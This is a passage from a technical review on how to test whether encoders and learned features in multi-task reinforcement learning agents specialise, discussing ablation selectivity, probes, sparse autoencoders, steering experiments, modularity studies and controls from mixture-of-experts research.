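A drop in success on drawer tasks does not show that encoder 2 specialises in drawers, since the agent may need it for every task. In one of the policies that Grant and colleagues studied, zeroing any single layer reduced the success rate on all four sets of tasks from 88–99% to zero. Each layer was therefore essential to all four sets rather than specialised for one.

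Let $D_j(\text{drawer})$ be the fall in success rate on the drawer tasks when encoder $j$ is removed, and $D_j(\text{other})$ the average fall on all other tasks. The encoder's selectivity for drawers is

$$S_j = D_j(\text{drawer}) - D_j(\text{other}).$$

$S_j$ needs to be compared with the effect of removing a random encoder, because drawer tasks may be easily disrupted by removing any encoder. With only six encoders, one can remove each of the other five in turn and average their selectivities. The final score is $S_j$ minus this average.

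The following numbers are invented.

| Agent | Encoder removed | Drop on drawer tasks | Drop on other tasks | Selectivity | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | claimed drawer encoder | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| A | average of the others | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 | |
| B | claimed drawer encoder | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| B | average of the others | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 | |
| C | claimed drawer encoder | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
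| C | average of the others | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.42 | |

Agent A has an encoder that specialises in drawer tasks, while all of agent B's tasks depend on the corresponding encoder. In agent C, removing that encoder has the same effect as in agent A, but removing any other encoder also worsens performance on the drawer tasks.

Removing the random encoder may change the sum less than removing the claimed one. A further control keeps all the encoders and adds a random vector with the same norm as $a_2 z_2$.

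The original success rate also limits how large a drop can be. An agent that inserts the peg in only 30% of episodes can't lose more than 0.30 on that task, so a complete failure there would look milder than a drop of 0.50 on drawers. Reporting each drop as a share of the original success rate helps. It also helps to remove only part of the encoder's contribution, for example by multiplying it by 0.7, so that no task's success rate falls to zero.

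The test needs a fair number of episodes. If drawer success falls from 0.95 to 0.45, the standard error of the drop is about 0.05 with 100 episodes each before and after, but 0.17 with 10. CARE's evaluation uses five episodes per task, so two drawer tasks would provide only 10.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied a similar test to language models. It identified the parts of five models that mattered most for each of six tasks, then removed them. For most tasks, this did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. But when the parts were whole attention heads and layer blocks, removing a task's own parts hurt performance on it by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's parts, depending on how the parts were identified. Sets of single neurons were much more specific to their task, but different examples of the same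 task used mostly different neurons. An encoder is also a large part, so it may be important to an agent's performance without being specific to one task.

Removing part of what a network has learned can selectively harm one task. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), researchers trained a language model on several tasks separately and merged the resulting weight changes. Leaving out one task's change lowered performance on that task by 7.1% on average and raised performance on the others by 0.6%. However, each change was already tied to one task because the tasks were trained separately.

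### Planned moves in Sokoban

The clearest example of an agent using what probes find comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone, without being given a model of the game to plan with. Its encoder feeds three memory layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square.

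The researchers tested whether these numbers encode the agent's future moves. For each square, a linear probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and, if so, from which direction. Another probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. These probes did far better than ones given the raw observation, so the agent had computed something about its future that isn't easy to read from the board.

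They then edited the plan in levels they had built with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory of each square on the short route. They also added the direction for the move that leads into the long route at the start of that route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test edits to the agent's own path and 200 to test edits to the path of a box.

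| Memory layer edited | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's path: probe directions | Box's path: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions were about as long as the probes' directions. They sometimes worked, and their success varied widely from one set to the next, so part of the effect on the agent's path may come simply from disturbing the short route. But disturbance alone can't easily explain success rates above 90%, because the agent had to finish the puzzle by a particular route. Bush and colleagues also found that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time around the time in training when these representations formed.

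This agent therefore relies on the plans its layers contain, but no layer specialises in either kind of plan. Both kinds can be read from all three layers, and editing any of the three changes the agent's behaviour. The levels also don't show whether an edit to a box's path leaves the agent's other abilities intact, and a claim of selectivity would need that evidence.

### Looking for parts with no fixed boundary

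Removing encoders one at a time can only reveal specialisation of individual encoders. An agent might store the drawer's position partly in encoder 2 and partly in encoder 5, and also use both for doors. No single encoder would then pass the selectivity test, even though the agent had a clear representation of the drawer.

Sparse autoencoders look for such representations without labels. As Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $u_i$ from a large learned collection:

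$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i u_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0.$$

A small network computes the amounts $f_i$ from $x$, and $c$ is a learned constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

so it rewards accurate copies that use small amounts of few directions. For example, the vector (0.71, 0.71) is 0.71 of the direction (1, 0) plus 0.71 of (0, 1), which costs 1.42 in the penalty. A collection that also includes the diagonal direction can write it as 1 times that direction, which costs only 1. If drawers regularly produce this diagonal pattern, the autoencoder will tend to give it a direction of its own. These directions and their amounts are the autoencoder's features. To switch feature $i$ off, one subtracts $f_i u_i$ from the original vector.

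Finding a feature in an encoder shows that the encoder contains that information, but not that the agent uses it. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an agent to sort shapes into buckets by a hidden rule. Features that were at least 80% precise covered 78.5% of the decisions about a given shape and all of those about a given bucket. But the researchers did not change any features to see how the agent would respond. They also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's choices, which makes it less surprising that its features match the chosen bucket.

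### A maze agent with several goals

Mini and colleagues studied an agent that had only one object to find, the cheese in a maze. They swapped activity between mazes. They also set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, and the agent often headed for the corresponding spot. Editing all 11 cheese channels steered the agent only slightly better, and moving the real cheese steered it better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

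Later researchers looked for similar channels in an agent with several goals. It played Heist, a maze game in which the player collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open locks on the way to a gem. They replayed the same moves in the same maze four times, with a different object at the end of the path each time. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. A channel's average activity followed nearly the same course in each run, with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96. This alone is weak evidence, because nearly everything in the four mazes was identical.

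A more direct test was to set one channel to various values at one spot in the maze. Different values sent the agent to different objects. Sparse autoencoders with four times as many features as the layer had channels also produced single features that could redirect the agent to several objects. If the agent had a separate code for each object that was merely mixed across channels, the autoencoders should have separated these codes. A linear probe on one whole layer could still identify the current target with 99.3% accuracy, even though no channel in these layers was devoted to one target. Only the first layer had channels that detected particular objects.

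The researchers could still redirect the agent. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, it normally went to the blue key 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. Such shifts may push the network outside its normal range, and the researchers could not predict which shift would lead to which object.

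Another intervention kept activity within its normal range. Strongly negative activity marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and faded once it had been there. When the researchers set this activity to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. Setting 13 of the 32 channels to zero was enough to keep it out of an arm, whichever object was there. The agent relies on these channels, but they encode places still to visit rather than particular objects. Steering an agent by changing part of its network therefore doesn't show that the part specialises in the object the agent ends up pursuing. The detailed results come mostly from one trained agent, so channels may have different roles in other agents.

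### Broad sensitivity in robot policies

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) searches for specialised features in two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. The researchers used the path of the robot's arm to find key moments in each episode, grouped similar moments into events such as grasping or releasing, and picked the features whose activity changed most clearly at those events. Then they switched off one feature at a time. The table gives average success rates, with a range where they tested four layers.

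| Part of the policy | No change | Event feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language backbone | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

Switching off a feature in the backbone made little difference. Switching one off in the action expert was usually catastrophic, but so was switching off features chosen only because they were highly active. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the action expert is broadly sensitive to disruption, rather than that its features are selective for events.

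They also tested selectivity by suppressing features from 30 events per policy, each on the task where they had found it and on a different task. To keep π0.5 from failing completely, they reduced its features only to 70% of their strength. OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points on the feature's own task and 17.3 on the other, while π0.5's fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. The 95% confidence intervals rule out an average selectivity (the extra drop on the feature's own task) of more than about 7 points for OpenVLA and 2 for π0.5.

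On average, these features are not specialised in single tasks, but they could still be specialised in a skill. A feature for closing the gripper should matter equally in any two tasks that involve grasping, so this test can't distinguish it from a feature that the robot needs all the time. Telling them apart would require comparing phases within an episode. Jin and colleagues switched features off for shorter periods and found that the timing mattered, but they chose one of the periods because the feature was especially active then.

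Another of their controls measured how much damage disturbance alone causes. In the last layer of the action expert, partly suppressing an event feature reduced success from 99.0% to 77.0%. An equally large change in a random direction reduced it to 89.0%, so nearly half of the drop did not depend on targeting a particular feature. A change along a high-variance direction, which can be found without a sparse autoencoder, reduced success to 79.5%.

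Ahmed and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested how individual features affect a robot's movements. They named features using one set of episodes and kept only the names that also fitted other episodes. In OpenVLA, none of the network's raw coordinates or neurons qualified for a name under the same rule. For 12 of 14 kinds of motion, fixing one named feature at a high value raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the same procedure moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. A feature's name can therefore predict a movement correctly but give the wrong direction for the feature's effect.

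This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' results. A feature that moves the arm to the left can have a highly specific effect and still be useful in every task, but it would be specialised for a motion rather than for drawers.

Individual features, like encoders, can have backups. When Grant and colleagues removed single features from their robot policies, between 28% and 92% of the combinations of concept and task showed no effect. Replacing a vector with an autoencoder's copy can also harm performance. In OpenVLA's last layer, the copy preserved 99.5% of the variance, but using it cut the success rate from 68.0% to 34.8%. To avoid this, Jin and colleagues subtracted only the chosen feature from the original vector.

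In an agent like CARE, one could train a sparse autoencoder on the encoders' weighted outputs, concatenated before the agent sums them. With six encoders that each output 50 numbers, every feature would be a direction in 300 dimensions, and the squared length of each block of 50 would show how much of the feature lies in each encoder. Specialisation would follow the division into encoders if, for example, a drawer feature had 90% of its squared length in encoder 2, but not if the feature were spread evenly over all six.

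The same selectivity test then applies to the feature. Suppose switching it off lowers performance by 0.50 on the drawer tasks and 0.05 on the others, while switching off any single encoder produces no such gap. The feature would then be a drawer specialist, but none of the encoders would be. It would be worth training the autoencoder several times before concluding this, because when Jin and colleagues did so, at most two of the top five features matched between any two runs.

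## Ruling out other explanations of the same evidence

People often conclude that encoders specialise without running the tests described so far. Some cite the design, because the encoders are separate networks, and others cite the scores, because an agent with a mixture beats one without. Those who do run probes can still conclude too much if they treat differences in what the encoders contain as a sign that they do different tasks. All three kinds of evidence can have other explanations, which control experiments help to rule out.

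### Separate parts that share a function

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether separate parts of a network take on separate functions under conditions that make this easy. Their network consists of two sub-networks of 100 neurons each, and each sub-network receives its own image of a handwritten digit. The network has to output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if one is odd and the other even. Each sub-network therefore only has to recognise its own digit and send the other sub-network a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd.

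The researchers varied $p$, the fraction of the possible connections between the two halves that the network actually has. There are 10,000 possible connections in each direction. A standard measure of how separate the parts are, the modularity $Q$, here works out as

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

It is 0 if the network has every connection and approaches 0.5 if it has none.

After training, they measured how strongly each sub-network was linked to each digit in three ways:

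- *Retrained readout*: fit a probe that names one of the digits, and record its accuracy. The probe saw only five neurons, because a probe on all 100 worked very well even when the sub-network's recurrent weights were random.
- *Weight mask*: keep the weights' values, search for the 5% of weights that best name one digit, and record what share of them lies in each sub-network.
- *Correlation*: record how similar the sub-network's activity is for pairs of inputs that have one digit in common.

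If $M_{\text{own}}$ is a sub-network's result for its own digit and $M_{\text{other}}$ its result for the other one, the specialisation index is

$$S = \frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}.$$

It is 1 for a complete specialist, 0 for a sub-network that treats both digits alike, and negative for one that favours the other sub-network's digit.

With the retrained readouts and the correlations, the index began to rise only when the network had fewer than 1% of the possible connections ($Q$ above 0.49). With the weight masks it rose earlier, but only slightly until the network had about 11% of the connections ($Q$ of 0.4). At about 18% ($Q$ of 0.35), there was little or no specialisation. Béna and Goodman suggest that the task may be partly responsible, because only one bit has to cross and even a few connections can carry it.

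The index is hard to compare across cases because it doesn't correct for chance. Guessing among ten digits gives an accuracy of 0.10, so a sub-network that identifies its own digit perfectly and the other only at chance gets 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 instead of 1. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, fixed this by rescaling each result so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, then taking the plain difference. The table shows the effect on invented accuracies.

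| Accuracy on own digit | Accuracy on other digit | 2021 index | 2025 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The old index gives the same score, 0.33, to a sub-network that is good at its own digit and to one that can barely recognise anything. Neither index distinguishes a sub-network that recognises both digits from one that recognises neither, so papers need to report the accuracies too. The later version also defines a score for the whole network, which is 0 if both sub-networks specialise in the same digit.

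The correction matters just as much for encoders. In the invented probe table for camera images, encoder 2 had an $R^2$ of 0.92 for the drawer's handle and 0.66 for the door's, so its old index was only 0.16. But the gripper's position alone predicts the two handles with an $R^2$ of 0.70 and 0.65. With these values as the zero points, encoder 2 scores 0.73 for the drawer and 0.03 for the door, and its index rises to 0.70.

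The 2025 version used smaller sub-networks of 25 neurons for its main result and replaced the weight masks with ablation, which measures how much worse the network recognises each digit without one of its halves. The conclusion stayed the same, with only weak specialisation even at a $Q$ above 0.4. What the later version adds is an account of when specialisation appears:

- It was much weaker when both sub-networks saw both digits. In that case the size of the sub-networks mattered most, and they specialised once neither was large enough to recognise both digits alone.
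- It disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, since knowing one then says a lot about the other.
- It was stronger when both halves fed a common output layer. With separate outputs, one half often made all the decisions and had to know both digits.
- It changed within a single trial. If only one digit was visible, both halves specialised in it, and the half whose own digit appeared later then switched. With many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate.

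CARE's encoders have no connections to each other, so they are as separate as possible by the structural measure. But they all receive the same 12 numbers, and shared input produced the least specialisation in Béna and Goodman's experiments. CARE's ablation scores also suggest that one encoder can do nearly the whole job, which would leave little need to divide the work. These are reasons to expect weak specialisation, though Béna and Goodman trained small networks on correct answers and did not use a router. A router could make CARE's encoders specialise in ways that those networks could not.

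A second group found the same thing in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, using a memory task with two independent channels. Their recurrent networks kept the channels mixed unless training penalised the information shared by two groups of neurons.

### A shuffled assignment

An encoder may get a high index for drawers simply because it was trained on the drawer tasks. In the hand-written version of CARE, one encoder serves only the two drawer tasks. An encoder trained on just two tasks will probably represent those two better than the other eight, whether or not they involve the same object.

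One can measure this effect by training more agents in which each encoder serves as many tasks as before, but the tasks are assigned at random. For example, the encoder that served the drawer tasks might now serve "open drawer" and "insert peg". If these encoders are just as specialised in their randomly assigned tasks, the high index shows only that the encoder served few tasks. If the agents also succeed just as often, grouping the tasks by object and skill brought no benefit. The hand-written agent's score of 0.80 has no such comparison.

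The same control works for learned routing if the weights are fixed within each task, as in CARE's published code. One would shuffle the rows of a trained agent's routing table, freeze it and train new agents with it. Shuffling changes which tasks share an encoder but preserves each encoder's total load and the sharpness of the routing. Some new agents should train with the original table, also frozen, because freezing may itself affect the score. It is best to discard shuffles that keep the drawer tasks or the window tasks together.

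### What raised the scores in Atari

In ordinary networks that learn Atari games, widening the layer after the encoder tends to lower the score. A 2024 paper on mixtures of experts in deep reinforcement learning found that replacing this layer with several experts raised the score, and that adding more experts raised it further. An ordinary layer widened to the same number of parameters as the mixture did worse. These results are consistent with the experts dividing up the work, but don't establish that they did.

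*Don't Flatten, Tokenize! Unlocking the Key to SoftMoE's Efficacy in Deep RL* (Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024) tested the components of the mixture to find which one produced the gain. Three of its researchers had also worked on the earlier paper. The main experiments trained Rainbow, an agent that learns to estimate the return of each action, on 20 Atari games, with five runs of 200 million steps per game. The researchers compared scores by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs.

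The mixture differs from the ordinary layer in how its input is arranged, as well as in its number of experts. An image encoder outputs a grid with $h \times w$ positions and $d$ channels. An ordinary agent flattens this grid into a list of $h \cdot w \cdot d$ numbers, whereas the mixture cuts it into $h \cdot w$ tokens, one for each position, with $d$ numbers each. In the version called SoftMoE, each expert then receives a few weighted averages of all the tokens.

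To separate the effects of the two differences, the researchers kept the tokens but used a single expert four times as wide. It scored about as well as four normal experts. The result held on all 60 games, with a simpler image encoder, and on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The researchers also gave tokens to an ordinary network without experts, using a simplified Rainbow, which significantly improved its score. The gain therefore came mostly from the tokens.

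With another agent, DQN, the single expert did not significantly improve on the ordinary network. But four experts had not helped DQN much either, so there was little gain to explain.

Sokar and colleagues also concluded, from less direct evidence, that the experts weren't specialised and that most were redundant. They let each expert process any number of tokens, which removed any need to specialise, and the score hardly changed. They also removed two of the four experts during training without lowering the score. But experts can divide up an image even when they don't need to, and the two that remained had time to learn what the removed ones had been doing. The researchers did not report what each expert responded to. Each agent played only one game, so its experts could not have specialised by task.

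A follow-up, *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced the gain to an even simpler cause, the number of weights between the encoder and the next layer. Suppose the grid has 11 × 11 positions and 32 channels, and the next layer has 512 units. Flattening the grid requires 11 × 11 × 32 × 512 weights, about 2 million. Averaging each channel over all positions first requires only 32 × 512, about 16,000.

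Several experiments pointed to this connection. Widening it alone lowered the score about as much as enlarging the whole network. Removing 90% of the connection's weights and leaving the rest of the network intact raised the score again. Plain averaging did better than the single expert and every other method compared, and was also the fastest.

This result doesn't fit well with Sokar and colleagues' earlier explanation that tokens help because they preserve the spatial layout, since averaging discards where on the grid each pattern occurred. Their evidence was that shuffling the encoder's output before cutting it into tokens gave the worst scores. Perhaps the shuffling lowered the scores by mixing up the channels, so that the same entry stood for something different in each token. The two papers agree, however, that the gain doesn't require several experts.

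The explanation can't apply directly to CARE, which reads a list of coordinates and has no grid to flatten. The follow-up covers only agents with image input, and Sokar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the finding extends further. Earlier mixtures of experts had brought no such gains to actor-critic agents, the family that includes CARE's algorithm, SAC. Sokar and colleagues suggest this was because those agents did not learn from images.

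### A single encoder of equal size

To find out whether a mixture's score depends on having several encoders, one should compare it with a single-encoder agent that has the same total number of parameters. The 2024 mixture paper had a control of equal size, but the control was misleading because its widened layer also received the encoder's output in a different way. A fair control changes only the number of encoders. For CARE, the single-encoder agent should therefore get the same task descriptions, pass them to the policy in the same way and train for as long.

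CARE's single-encoder version scored 0.79, close to the 0.84 of the version with six encoders. If the single encoder had the same design as each of the six, it had only a sixth of their combined parameters, so the difference in size alone could explain the gap.

A single encoder can be matched to a mixture of six by parameter count. Suppose each encoder in the mixture has 12 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and 50 outputs. With one bias per unit, each has 650 + 2,550 + 2,550 = 5,750 parameters, so the six have 34,500. A single encoder with the same inputs and outputs but hidden layers of width $w$ has $w^2 + 64w + 50$ parameters, so $w$ should be about 156. If its layers were six times as wide, with 300 units each, it would have more than three times as many parameters as the whole mixture. Wide layers can be hard to train, so it is safer to try several widths and report them all.

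If the single encoder does equally well, the score is not evidence of specialisation. The encoders in the mixture might still specialise, but one would have to examine them to find out.

Forced specialisation can fail to help. In *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL settings* (2024), agents learned three games at once. The baseline scored 0.63, an agent that learned the routing in all its layers scored 0.56, and an agent with an expert assigned to each game in its last layer scored 0.53. The assigned experts did slightly better than the baseline on Space Invaders (0.95 against 0.90) but much worse on Breakout (0.28 against 0.46). Adding a training term that acts on how evenly the routing spreads had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that specialisation plays only a limited role in performance, though they call the test of assigned experts preliminary. Mittal and colleagues,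 by contrast, found that a perfect division helped on their made-up problems, so the benefit seems to depend on the setting.

### Different contents, same task

Encoders that serve the same task can differ as much as encoders that serve different tasks. Finding clearly different information in two encoders with probes is therefore not enough to show that they serve different tasks.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined agents trained with actor-critic methods such as PPO, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. The actor and critic can share an encoder or have separate encoders that read the same game frames.

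The researchers measured what each representation contains using mutual information, which is how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about something else, such as the return. They estimated it from the distances between neighbouring points in a sample of 4,096 steps per trained agent. The table shows how each separate encoder differs from a shared one for PPO on Procgen.

| What the representation gives information about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
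|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| The return from here on | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two representations come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Its actor only has to detect whether the current part is defective, while its critic has to predict the remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are left and therefore on which level the agent is playing. An actor that received only the critic's ideal representation could not distinguish good parts from bad ones. Because accepting a bad part ends the episode, its best policy would be to reject everything.

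Someone who probed these two encoders without knowing the design might call one a "level recogniser" and the other an "action encoder", and assume that they handled different games. Similarly, two encoders in a drawer task might both work on the drawer, with one encoding the time left until it is open and the other the direction to pull.

One number in the table needs a different explanation. The actor's encoder gained 37% more information about the return, although it is not trained to do this. The researchers therefore measured how much of this information was in the observations and what share each encoder kept. The shared encoder kept 89.3% and the actor's separate encoder kept 90.1%, which is no real difference. The gain came from the observations, which contained more information about the return. The critic's estimates are used in the actor's updates, and this seems to steer the agent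 towards situations where the observations are more informative about the return. A probe score can therefore rise because the agent visits different places, even if the encoder is no better at extracting the information.

The result for the levels is different because the actor's encoder itself changed. The share it kept fell from 65.2% to 52.3%.

Two separate encoders also have twice as many parameters as one, which could explain their better performance. However, Garcin and colleagues found that the separate version still outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters. The number of training passes also differed in the published settings. The shared network made three passes over each batch of experience, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic nine. The extra passes might partly explain why the separate critic encodes more information about the training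 levels. Still, in two related algorithms, the actor and critic also differed in the direction the theory predicts.

SAC also has an actor and a critic, so a report on the encoders of an agent like CARE should specify whether each encoder feeds the actor, the critic or both. Otherwise, readers could mistake a difference between the actor and the critic for a difference between drawers and doors.

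### The same tasks under another objective

The objective can also shape a representation when there is only one encoder. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents on the same maze, where reaching the goal takes six left-or-right choices. One used DQN, which learns the value of each action and picks the best. The other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The networks were identical up to the output layers, and both agents learned to solve the maze.

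The researchers asked which maze positions each network treats as alike. In a two-by-two grid with the goal in one corner, for example, the two cells next to the goal are mirror images, and the problem looks the same from both if the actions are mirrored too. The cells have the same value, but the agent has to move up from one and right from the other. A representation could therefore group positions by symmetry, which puts these two cells together, or by best action, which separates them.

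The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the representations of every pair of positions in the maze. In the DQN agent, symmetric positions had similar representations, while positions with the same best action had representations only slightly more similar than average. The PPO agent showed the opposite pattern.

Of all pairs of positions, 2.4% are symmetric and 30% share the best action. Most symmetric pairs (62%) also share the best action, which may account for the DQN agent's slight grouping by action. But only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric, so symmetry can't explain why the PPO agent groups positions by action.

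DQN and PPO differ in their training data as well as their objectives. DQN learns from a store of old experience, while PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. The researchers therefore added SARSA, which learns values, as DQN does, but from fresh experience, as PPO does, and compared all three on a smaller maze. SARSA grouped the positions in the same way as DQN. This makes the objective a more likely cause than the training data, although SARSA also received extra rewards for getting closer to the goal.

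It is less clear that DQN has learned symmetry itself. Halvagal and colleagues note that in this maze, grouping positions by symmetry coincides with grouping them by value. The DQN network may simply give similar representations to positions with similar values. This would fit the finding by Garcin and colleagues that critics specialised in value once they had their own encoders.

The pattern was weaker in less regular settings. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, both agents grouped states by action, but only DQN also gave mirrored states similar representations. In Pong, DQN represented mirrored frames as only slightly more similar, and PPO grouped frames by action only near the output.

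The difference may affect what an agent can reuse. The researchers trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps and then moved them to another. Across six pairs of games, earlier training raised PPO's average return in one pair and DQN's in five, though one of DQN's gains was only 0.01. In the sixth pair, earlier training on Space Invaders halved DQN's return on Pong, from 11.8 to 5.9. With three runs per pair, this evidence is suggestive at best, and the researchers describe the link as a correlation.

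Suppose encoder 2 of a CARE agent gives similar outputs throughout the drawer tasks and different ones elsewhere. To test whether the drawers or the objective causes this, one could train the same network on the same tasks with a different objective, such as PPO's instead of SAC's. But changing the algorithm also changes other things, as the SARSA experiment shows. A more precise method is to keep SAC and use stop-gradients, so that only the critic's training signal reaches the encoders in some agents and only the actor's in others. All the agents should process the same recorded frames, since their own episodes would differ.

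If the drawer encoder appears under every objective, the tasks are the more likely cause. If it appears only when the critic trains the encoders, it may represent how close the agent is to success, and the drawer tasks may stand out because the agent completes them faster. Comparing drawer and window frames with equal estimated values would test this, since an encoder for closeness to success should give similar outputs for both and a drawer encoder should not. The result would not change what encoder 2 does in the original agent, but it would help decide whether "drawer encoder" is the right name for it.

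## Building the specialisation in and checking that it holds

A designer can decide before training which part of an agent will deal with drawers, instead of searching the trained agent for a drawer encoder. The main ways to do this are to change the encoder, its input, the information that reaches the policy, or the training loss. Each introduces an assumption, and there is a mathematical reason why some such assumption is needed.

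### Why data alone are not enough

In a "disentangled" representation, each entry follows a single factor behind the data, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can reliably find such a representation from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

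A simple case shows why. Suppose the positions of a drawer's handle and a gripper, $z_1$ and $z_2$, vary independently and both follow a standard normal distribution. Now define

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These two quantities are also independent and standard normal, and they determine both positions exactly. An encoder that outputs $(u, v)$ therefore accounts for the images as well as one that outputs $(z_1, z_2)$, even though $u$ and $v$ each combine the positions of both objects.

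The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Infinitely many invertible functions $f$ give $f(z)$ the same distribution as $z$ while making every entry of $f(z)$ depend on every factor. No method can therefore determine from the observations alone whether $z$ or $f(z)$ produced them.

Locatello and colleagues point out that disentanglement can still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a good assumption can exploit. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to agents, which see observations in order, choose actions and receive rewards. The paper lists interaction and order in time among the promising ways around the problem. But reward may not solve it, because the layer after the encoder can turn $(u, v)$ back into the two positions, so an agent can get the same reward with either encoder.

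Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to encourage disentanglement. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. The method and its penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The researchers found no way to recognise the good runs without labels. So even a designer who builds in an assumption needs labelled data to check whether it worked in a particular run. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

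### One slot for each object

A slot is a vector that is meant to hold one object. In slot attention, the most common way to fill slots, a network first computes features for every position $i$ in the image. Each of $K$ slots compares itself with each position, which gives a score $c_{ik}$ for slot $k$. A softmax across the slots turns the scores into weights:

$$w_{ik} = \frac{\exp(c_{ik})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \exp(c_{il})}$$

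The slots' weights at each position add up to 1, so a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others. If one slot has a weight of 0.9 at the drawer's handle, the other slots' weights there add up to 0.1. Each slot is then updated with the average of the features, weighted by that slot's weights, and the procedure repeats. During training, a decoder rebuilds the image, or features of it, from the slots, which requires no object labels.

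CARE's routing weights divide a whole observation among encoders, whereas slot attention divides an image position by position. The slots also share network parameters, so the agent represents the drawer with a vector rather than a separate network.

The built-in assumption is that scenes consist of separate objects. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, each slot captures exactly one object. Roughly, the parts of an object in the image must share information with each other but not with other objects, and the model must preserve this division. The paper notes that existing methods did not explicitly train models to preserve it.

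The designer also has to choose the number of slots. With too few, two objects must share a slot or the encoder must leave something out. *Slot-MPC* (2026) uses four slots of 128 numbers each, enough for the agent, the objects and the background in its scenes, and carries them over from one frame to the next, which helps each slot stay with its object. Small objects can disappear even when there are enough slots. *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026) computes slots from image patches. Small cubes cover few patches, and they often merged with the robot or the background.

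Results for agents are mixed. In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) report that their slot-based agent outperformed two leading agents without slots, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on robot tasks that require relating objects to each other. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result against DreamerV3 using "particles", which resemble slots but have separate entries for an object's position, size and appearance. Although their model reconstructed images at least as well as DreamerV3 by most measures, the agent trained on it learned to reach for a cube but struggled to grasp and lift it.

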